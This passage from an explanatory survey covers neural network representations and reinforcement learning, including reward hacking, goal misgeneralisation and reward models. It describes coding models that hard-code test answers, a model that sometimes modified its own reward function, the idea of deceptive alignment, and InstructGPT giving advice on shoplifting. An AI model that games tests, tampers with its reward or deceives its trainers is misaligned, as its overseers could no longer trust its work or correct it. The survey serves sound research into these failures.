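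Shai and colleagues therefore expected networks to keep such belief states apart, even though the training loss scores only next-token predictions. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state of this process can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. Together the points form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final activations to the belief states, and the map's output showed the same fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they fitted it to belief states shuffled among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone had not created the fractal.

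In another process, many of the 36 belief states lead to the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's internal states closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but followed the distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole arrangement of belief states, which appeared only in the combined activations of all layers.

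This is good evidence that the structure of the data shapes a network's internals, but the loss alone does not determine them. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer for the second process that solves the task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The linear arrangement therefore reflects what gradient descent tends to find in transformers. Architecture matters too. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that attention, which combines information from different positions in a text, modifies the ideal pattern of updates.

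Later work extended the finding to full-sized language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could read the belief states from the activations, with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 in the best layer. The researchers also overwrote the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the new values fitted the belief state, and became much worse when the values came from an unrelated one.

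Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, but the smallest model still sometimes did no better than a rule that looks only at the last letter. There is less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found 13 groups of features in Gemma-2-9B that might form a belief geometry, and calls the result preliminary.

### Do capable models converge on one representation?

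In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much broader proposal that as networks become more capable, their representations converge, even across different data and objectives, because all the data reflect the same underlying reality. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared the resulting representations. One measure finds each item's nearest neighbours in each model's representation and counts how many the two models share. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

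How much convergence researchers find depends on the measure they use. Huh and colleagues found only limited convergence with standard measures of linear similarity, the kind of similarity the identifiability theorem is about, and more when they compared nearest neighbours. Similarity scores can also rise just because a network is larger. A wider network has more dimensions in which to resemble another by chance, and a deeper one has more layers from which to pick the best match. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling which caption goes with which picture and measuring how high the scores still get. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses 500 such shuffles to calibrate the scores of 204 pairs of models.

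*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for model width and depth and found little evidence that the overall geometry of representations converges as models grow. Larger models were more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between items. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that similarity continues to increase with newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, though a vision model and a language model are still much less similar than two models of the same kind.

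The shared structure also seems to be coarse. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share distinctions that match human judgements. But in *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), similarity scores separated matching captions from obviously wrong ones but were about as high for captions with only small errors as for matching ones. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations, that the mismatch comes from the data, and that greater scale should not remove it.

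The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which capable models converge on roughly the same similarities between things. We can infer little from this about how the models compute those similarities.

### Nearly identical outputs with unrelated representations

The identifiability theorem assumes exactly equal outputs, which separately trained networks almost never have. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations, at least when KL divergence measures how close the outputs are.

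Their construction is easy to follow with four classes and two-dimensional representations. Each class has an output vector g(y), drawn as an arrow from the centre of a page: cat points up, dog right, truck down and ship left. For simplicity, the representation f(x) of every picture is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of the correct class.

Swapping the arrows for dog and truck, and moving the pictures of dogs and trucks along with them, gives a second model. Both models classify every picture correctly, but no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, and cat and truck pictures are opposite each other in the first model but at right angles in the second.

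Finally, lengthen all the output vectors in both models by the same factor and leave the representations of the pictures where they are. Each model becomes more confident in the correct class, and the divergence between the two models shrinks:

| Length of output vectors | Probability of correct class | KL divergence between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 |

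As the length grows without limit, the KL divergence tends to zero, but the two models' representations of the pictures stay fixed and so never become linearly equivalent. The models still disagree about how likely each wrong answer is. For a picture of a cat at length 10, the original model gives "dog" about 22,000 times the probability of "truck", and the rearranged model reverses this ratio. This disagreement adds little to the KL divergence, which weights each difference by the probability of the output, because both probabilities are tiny. Training failed to correct Lan and colleagues' counting networks for a similar reason, as the strings they got wrong almost never occurred.

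In Nielsen and colleagues' own numerical version, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. They measured linear similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of vectors perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. This correlation never rose above 0.001. Their result implies that two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero cross-entropy on data with one correct label per input and still have representations that are far from linearly equivalent.

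The theorem proves that such pairs exist. Nielsen and colleagues chose the permutation and the lengths by hand, and their proof does not show how often training produces anything similar.

In one experiment, ten networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks differed only in their random seed, and each had a last representation limited to two dimensions. Cats were next to dogs and cars next to trucks in all ten networks, but the positions of other classes varied. In one network the trucks were between the cars and the ships, and in another they were between the cars and the horses. These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

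These two networks had the same loss but different representations. They do not illustrate the theorem, though, because their outputs were far from identical, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. They also had only two dimensions in which to represent ten classes, and a network with more dimensions might not have to place some classes closer together than others.

Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, on an artificial task with points in a plane, and kept those with over 90 per cent accuracy. Wider networks were more similar to one another in both their outputs and their representations. The researchers compared outputs using a new distance based on how differences in log-probability vary. Unlike KL divergence, this distance limits how far apart the representations can be.

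A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), found that ordinary training can produce the mismatch too. It studied distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's output probabilities. The teachers classified pictures of birds into 33 classes. They had also learned from labels for attributes such as crest colour, which a linear probe could then read from their representations. Some students minimised KL divergence from the teacher, while others minimised a distance between their logits (the scores before they become probabilities) and the teacher's. This distance counts every output equally, however improbable.

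| Network | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy of probe for attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Student trained on logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.75 |

Guessing the attribute would score 0.03, so the students trained on KL divergence had lost almost all information about it, even though they named birds slightly better than their teachers did. The other students recovered most of this information from the teachers' outputs, so it was available there, but much of it lay in the relative sizes of very small probabilities. Someone who tested only the outputs would have mistaken the KL-trained students for faithful copies of their teachers.

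KL divergence can still guarantee similar representations if no probability is too small. With τ as the smallest probability that either model gives to any output,

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models, and they acknowledge that other researchers observe linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), for example, reports that pre-trained models are close to identifiable within a margin of error. If the loss does not guarantee this similarity, something else about training must help to produce it.

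### Which of the equally good solutions training finds

A likely contributor is implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that have the same loss. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₂ is twice x₁ and the correct answer is five times x₁. Any pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 then has zero loss.

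Starting with both weights at zero, gradient descent changes w₂ twice as fast as w₁, because x₂ is twice as large, and it stops at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. A procedure that always changed both weights by the same amount would stop at 1.67 for each. Gradient descent starting from w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0 would stop at 4.2 and 0.4. All three models make the same predictions on the training data, but for a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, they predict 1, 1.67 and 4.2.

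In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues looked for this effect in language models. They used simplified datasets on which models could reach the lowest statistically possible loss. They produced models with this same minimal pre-training loss in three ways: by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, by making the model larger, and by changing the training algorithm. The models still performed differently on later tasks.

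Flatness did correlate with later performance. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Because gradient descent uses random batches, the parameters keep jittering even near a minimum. This jitter tends to push them out of steep-sided valleys, where it raises the loss, but they can stay in flat ones. Liu and colleagues proved that this noise favours flatter solutions in language models, and that in one artificial language the flattest of the minimal-loss solutions transfers to the later task.

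These experiments isolate a case that is rare in practice. Language models trained on ordinary text stop short of the minimum loss, and among them a lower pre-training loss usually goes with better performance on later tasks. Implicit bias matters most when choosing between two models with nearly the same loss.

### Two algorithms for the same sum

The comparisons so far have mostly been of representations, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared mechanisms in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 10 gives 6). Once the networks had learned to do this accurately, the researchers worked out how they did it.

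The networks placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock. Some then used what the researchers call the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. If the numbers are at angles α and β, trigonometry gives

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

and a similar formula gives the sine. A network that follows this method has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

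Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that angle gives 6. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, and doubling that angle also gives 6. The network therefore only has to determine which slice of the disc contains the midpoint, as if the disc were a pizza. But when two numbers are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

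This weakness also helps tell the two algorithms apart. In a Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two inputs, while in a Clock network it hardly does. Networks whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally learned the Pizza algorithm, which makes sense because equal weighting amounts to taking an average. Varying the strength of attention and the width of the network produced sharp transitions between the two algorithms. Small changes in the settings or the initial weights could change which one a network learned.

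The experiment shows that accuracy on a task does not determine the algorithm, even when the task is simple arithmetic. Architecture accounts for part of the difference between the two algorithms, however, so the experiment is not a pure case of one training set-up producing two outcomes. How different the algorithms are also depends on the level of description. Both place numbers on circles and recover the sum as an angle, so a probe for circles alone would detect them in either network.

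### One picture from two very different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. The paper questions the assumption that better performance brings better internal representations, which it calls representational optimism. Its networks each produce a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the whole image. Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so we can display its values as a picture too and follow how the network builds up its output.

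Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that generate the same image of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. An evolutionary algorithm varied the weights and structure of the networks that generated the pictures, and after many generations one network produced the skull. The other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce that skull. For the comparison, Kumar and colleagues converted the Picbreeder network into a standard layered form without changing what it computes.

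The evolved and trained networks produced the same picture of a skull, but their hidden units looked very different. The evolved network built the skull from orderly parts. The trained network had what the researchers call a fractured entangled representation. The information behind one concept, such as the symmetry of a face, was split into disconnected pieces (fractured), and changing one feature also disturbed unrelated ones (entangled). When the researchers varied individual weights, the changes isolated single concepts in the picture far better in the evolved network. They suspect that large models have the same problem as the trained network, and that it limits their ability to generalise, create and keep learning.

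An obvious objection is that a network that draws one picture is a poor model of a network trained on a large part of the Internet. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture contains the network's output for every possible input, so they compare it with a language model's responses to every possible prompt. This answers the concern about the number of cases, but the two networks also differ in how much they need to generalise. The skull network trains on the whole picture and can succeed by fitting each region separately. A language model has to predict text it has never seen and store far more facts than the picture contains, so it may gain more from reusing one mechanism in many places.

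The two networks also differ in several ways. The evolved network grew from smaller ones, its structure changed along the way, human visitors guided the search, and nobody set a skull as the target. Any of these could explain its tidier internals. Kumar and colleagues accept part of this point, as they suspect that any method that optimises for a single fixed target, not just gradient descent, is likely to have the same effect. They also present their paper as a hypothesis to investigate, supported by evidence from what they call a toy domain.

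Results from other small networks are mixed. Researchers found compact, regular structure in the transformers that learned belief states and modular addition, which were also trained by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed objective. But Zhong and colleagues' networks often ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, which resembles the redundancy that Kumar and colleagues describe.

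## Does a system trained on a reward pursue that reward?

Two networks with the same loss can differ in their mechanisms and in the goals they pursue. The natural guess is that a system trained by reinforcement learning pursues its reward, but whether this is right depends on what the reward does during training.

### Where the reward enters the update

Policy-gradient methods, which developers use for game-playing agents and chatbots alike, adjust a policy directly. In a situation s, the policy gives each possible action a the probability π(a|s). If R(a) is the reward for an action, the average reward is

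J = Σ π(a|s) × R(a), summed over all actions.

R(a) does not depend on the policy's parameters, so a small change to a parameter affects J only through the probabilities. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, which gives

gradient of J = Σ π(a|s) × R(a) × gradient of log π(a|s).

This is an average over the actions the policy takes, so a computer can estimate it by letting the policy act. The simplest method, REINFORCE, in effect makes this update after an action:

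new parameters = old parameters + η × R × gradient of log π(a|s),

where η is again the learning rate. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The reward determines how far the parameters move that way, or, if it is negative, how far they move the opposite way.

Suppose a robot in a corridor has a policy with one parameter, θ, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). θ starts at 0, so that probability is 0.5. The robot goes right and receives a reward of 1. The gradient is one minus the current probability, so with a learning rate of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of going right rises to 0.62. A second rewarded move to the right raises the probability to 0.71, but a reward of 0 would have left θ unchanged.

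After these two moves, the policy consists of the number 0.88 and a rule for turning it into a probability. It contains no estimate of the reward or description of what earned it. Practical methods are more elaborate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, trains a second component, the critic, to predict future reward, and weights each update by how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted. The reward still affects the policy only by weighting its updates. A large policy network might come to represent its reward if that helped it choose rewarded actions, but the update does not require it to.

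### The argument that reward is not the target

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued from this role of reward that trained agents will not generally pursue reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

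In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as those that detect rubbish and steer towards it. If the robot later learns that the button changes its network, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because no earlier reward strengthened any computation about pressing it. If the room had blue walls, they would also be present at every reward, but nobody would expect the robot to tidy up in order to see them.

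Turner disputes the common objection that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. He answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. If reward always comes from reaching some goal, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal. He also rejects an appeal to convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest possible reward. These theorems depend on thorough exploration, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

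The essay makes two claims, and the first is better supported. It says that reward weights updates and does not, by itself, express what the agent values, which follows from the formula. The second claim, that trained agents will not mainly value reward, is a prediction about which computations training will strengthen. Turner expected an agent to care about things like tidying before it understood its reward, and then to avoid any action that would make it care about something else. He allowed that it might have a weaker, secondary interest in reward.

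In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free algorithms learn which actions to take without learning to predict the results.

### Systems that do target reward

Some systems pursue reward by design. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, simulates possible continuations of a game and favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. Both select for high predicted reward each time they run, so an error in the prediction changes what they pursue.

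Model-free training can also produce a policy that keeps track of its reward. When only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left if the experimenter swaps the levers after training. If the network instead has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the experimenter swaps the levers repeatedly during training, the best policy is to stay with a lever while it gives rewards and switch after a few failures. A network that has learned this policy will switch levers even after its parameters stop changing. The training algorithm makes no predictions, but the policy uses past rewards to get more of them. It is unclear whether such a network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because pulling levers involves no task apart from the reward.

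In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect something similar in more capable systems. Once a system understands the world well, he argued, choosing actions that it expects to lead to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first approach. The two approaches diverge when graders make mistakes. For example, if people sometimes give high ratings to confident errors, a model that predicts ratings will score better than one that only tries to be right. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, replied that this advantage need not be decisive. Penalties on a network's weights might favour a policy with slightly lower reward, and an agent that already has the task as its goal might avoid experiences that would change that goal.

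Later work compares several candidate motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that reinforcement learning could favour the behaviour of a system that pursues reward, a system with a patchwork of habits or a system with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis. A reward-seeking system chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. This goal is simple and needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, but Redwood argues that the same is true of several related motives.

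Training on many kinds of task could also favor thoughts about reward, since these could be strengthened on every task, while a habit useful for one task is strengthened only on that task. Turner raised this possibility himself, but added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

These arguments all concern what is plausible, and high reward in training cannot show which is right. The answer still matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, systems that behave almost identically in training can act very differently in deployment if their motives differ.

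### Does reward hacking refute the argument?

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This looks like a system pursuing reward.

Turner later answered that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution that scores well, as the coding model does. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the number that records it. The 2022 essay denied only that training would produce reward optimisation, and Turner considers nearly all the reward hacking observed in language models to be specification gaming.

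The policy-gradient update supports this distinction. If a model passes by hard-coding answers, the update makes similar code more probable, whatever led the model to write it. The model can therefore learn to hard-code answers without having a concept of reward. Redwood's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* makes a similar judgement, describing naturally arising reward hacking as probably "rote and reflexive".

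A record of hacking is not enough to tell whether a coding model seeks reward or has a habit of hard-coding. Suppose we credibly tell the model that the tests no longer count and that a reviewer will instead reward code that solves the general problem. A model with a habit of hard-coding should continue, while a reward-seeking model should stop. However, a model that does what users ask would also stop, so a good experiment also needs cases in which the grader rewards something the user does not want.

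Reward hacking therefore does not refute Turner, but his prediction has less support than his answer might suggest. He points to an Anthropic experiment in which researchers led a model towards tampering step by step, and it modified its own reward function in well under one per cent of trials. But a model could value reward and still leave the function alone, for instance because it expected tampering to fail. Turner acknowledges that experimental data on reward optimisation without tampering is lacking. He also notes that a model that mentions "reward" in its reasoning may only mean doing well, or may be repeating text about AI from its training data.

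Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he expected agents to acquire other values before they learned about reward. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-related reasoning from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

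### Goals that matched the reward only in training

A system that does not pursue its reward may pursue something that accompanied the reward in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a capable agent might go to the doors or to the red objects.

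If the agent is a mesa-optimiser, it runs an internal search of its own, and the goal of that search is its mesa-objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the agent robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the reward across different situations, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. An agent that searches for red objects when the reward was for something else has failed at inner alignment, whereas the failure would be one of outer alignment if the programmers had mistakenly written a reward for reaching red objects.

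Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the paper, commented under Turner's essay that the paper already contained the essay's basic point. Turner replied that the paper still called the reward an objective, and that reward is better understood as a schedule of updates. Van Merwijk considered this mostly a difference in terminology. For the red-door agent, at least, both accounts imply that high reward in training does not determine which goal the agent has learned.

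### CoinRun

The red-door agent was hypothetical, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with real agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers used PPO to train agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then moved the coin to random places.

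The agents were still good at avoiding obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from a failure of capability, in which an agent gets stuck or dies.

The update formula explains why training could not prevent this. Suppose a second developer rewards agents for reaching the place where the coin always lies in training, rather than for reaching the coin itself. In the training levels, this reward equals the original one at every step. If both developers started from the same parameters and made the same random choices, they would calculate the same updates and end up with exactly the same network, so examining it could not reveal which reward its developer had in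 mind. Which goal the agent learned therefore depended on the implicit bias of the network and the algorithm. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "move right" was easier to learn than "move to the coin".

The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels, to see how much variety would remove the ambiguity between going to the coin and going right. Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when only 2 per cent of levels had a randomly placed coin, and fell further as the share rose. In those levels, agents earned more reward by going to the coin than by only going right.

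The agents' critic had learned a different wrong goal. It predicted high reward at the end of a level, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The same training run had thus produced a policy that went right and a critic that predicted high reward near the wall, and neither matched the actual reward. Even a planning system designed to maximise predicted reward would have headed for the wall if it relied on this critic.

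In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this was a success depends on whether the designers wanted gems or lines, and the training reward would have been the same in either case.

### How to read a success rate of 59 per cent

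An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, since many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but without a comparison, this rate doesn't show that the agent had partly learned to pursue coins.

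Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The baseline got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, and the trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. Even this advantage may not come from learning to seek coins, because the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, and so survived long enough to pass more coins. The researchers also saw it jump up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

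A better baseline would be an agent with the same skill at the game but no knowledge of where the coin is. Shah, Varma and colleagues came close to this in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), when they repeated the CoinRun experiment and tested the trained agent with an invisible coin. It earned nearly the same reward as with a visible one. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible-coin baseline, and found slightly less goal misgeneralisation than that baseline implied, so the coin may have had a small influence on their agents.

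Armstrong and colleagues tested their own company's method, which lets an agent explore some of the new levels without reward, forms two hypotheses about what the reward was for, and shows a person an example of each. After the person chose one and the agent trained further on its own estimate of the reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check it, but the result fits the explanation above, that the agent lacked one piece of information missing from the original training levels.

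### Why a correct reward is not enough

The CoinRun reward was correct in every level, including the test levels, and an agent that ran past the coin got no reward. This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, in which unintended behaviour earns a high reward.

In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that partner too, and its reward became more and more negative, so it did worse than if it had done nothing.

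Like the network with the two levers, this agent received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. But its partner had always been right during training, so the agent had never needed to use the penalties. A policy that receives its reward as input won't learn to respond to it unless doing so increases reward during training.

Short training episodes can also hide the difference between two goals. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward by collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields, which had never earned them reward, after the monsters were gone, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes,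 which included periods without monsters, removed the problem.

Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does. More varied training helped in each case above where they or Langosco and colleagues tried it. It is hard to know in advance which variety matters, because some features of the world stay the same throughout training and nobody thinks to vary them.

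*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a reward can be wrong and also generalise badly, and that reward tampering can itself count as goal misgeneralisation. A system that learned to pursue the recorded reward would behave well as long as doing the task was the only way to raise that reward.

### Which claims require an internal search

None of these experiments establishes that the agents search for anything. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. A network could run to the right in CoinRun by reacting to each picture on the screen, without comparing possible plans.

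"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralisation by behaviour alone. The definition compares two explanations of a system's path: that it is an agent pursuing some reward, or that it is a "device" following a fixed rule. If the first explanation makes the path more probable and the system still earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, the probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for paths to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger settings, and a simple program that always heads for one fixed square would also count as an agent.

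Shah and colleagues likewise require no internal representation of a goal, but they add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Turner also defines a reward optimiser by its behaviour. By contrast, the terms "mesa-optimiser" and "mesa-objective" apply only to systems that perform a search, as does "inner alignment" as Hubinger and colleagues define it. Some later writers, including Shah and colleagues, use "inner misalignment" more loosely for any mismatch between the training objective and the goal that best describes the system's behaviour.

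Whether a system follows a reflex or plans towards a goal affects what we can predict about it. An agent with a reflex for running right will run right in new levels, but it cannot work out an unfamiliar route to the right-hand end. A system that searches over plans might find methods that training never rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system scores well in training only because this serves some other objective. That too would require a system that can take the consequences of its own behaviour into account. CoinRun is evidence that learned goals can differ from the reward, but not that systems will pursue those goals by planning.

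### Evidence from language models

Goal misgeneralisation can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then works out a sum. Each example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first replied "What's 6?". The computer had asked at least one question in every example, although Gopher's instructions were to answer once it had all the values.

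The behaviour of larger models is harder to interpret because nobody can inspect all of their training. InstructGPT, an early chatbot model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. It may have learned from harmless questions to give informative answers, then done the same for harmful ones. But OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice during training. In that case the flaw was in the reward, and the model generalised correctly from it.

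More recent work has studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of examples makes it misbehave much more broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralisation as a form of unintended generalisation, and lists training sets that contain harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and reward hacking. The resemblance is only partial, because goal misgeneralisation occurs despite a correct training objective, whereas some of these training sets directly teach bad behaviour. A model that misbehaves broadly also need not be pursuing a single goal. In CoinRun, researchers knew both candidate goals and could move the coin to test which one the agent pursued, but with a misaligned language model they first have to work out what the candidates are.

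## What changes when the objective is itself learned or has many parts?

In CoinRun, anyone could read the reward in the game's code. The reward that trains a chatbot to give good answers usually comes from a reward model, which is a large trained network. Researchers have to study this second network to find out which answers it scores highly. Most chatbots also train on several other objectives.

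### How developers fit a reward model

To collect data for a reward model, developers have a language model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a reward r, and that

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. The predicted probability that a person chooses one answer over another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Training lowers the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is the cross-entropy loss for predicting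 which answer the person chose.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 12 and 11. We could add 10 to the reward for every answer to one prompt and subtract 4 from the reward for every answer to another, and the loss would stay the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Human comparisons cannot distinguish between equivalent reward functions, so an answer that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another.

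The scores also don't show how much raters disagree. If 73 per cent of choices favour answer a over answer b, the fitted gap between the two scores is 1, whether every rater leans slightly towards a or 73 per cent of raters strongly prefer a and the rest strongly prefer b.

### What reward models learn besides preferences

A reward model can predict most human choices and still rely on features that its developers never meant to reward, such as length. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.488 between the length of an answer and its score from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Longer answers are sometimes better, so part of such a correlation may be legitimate, but a policy trained to maximize the score can also learn to add length that doesn't improve the answer.

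A reward model returns one number, so researchers can test it more exhaustively than a chatbot. Christian (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Models trained on similar objectives differed substantially. They overvalued common tokens, their scores depended on the framing of the question, and some showed biases towards particular identity groups.

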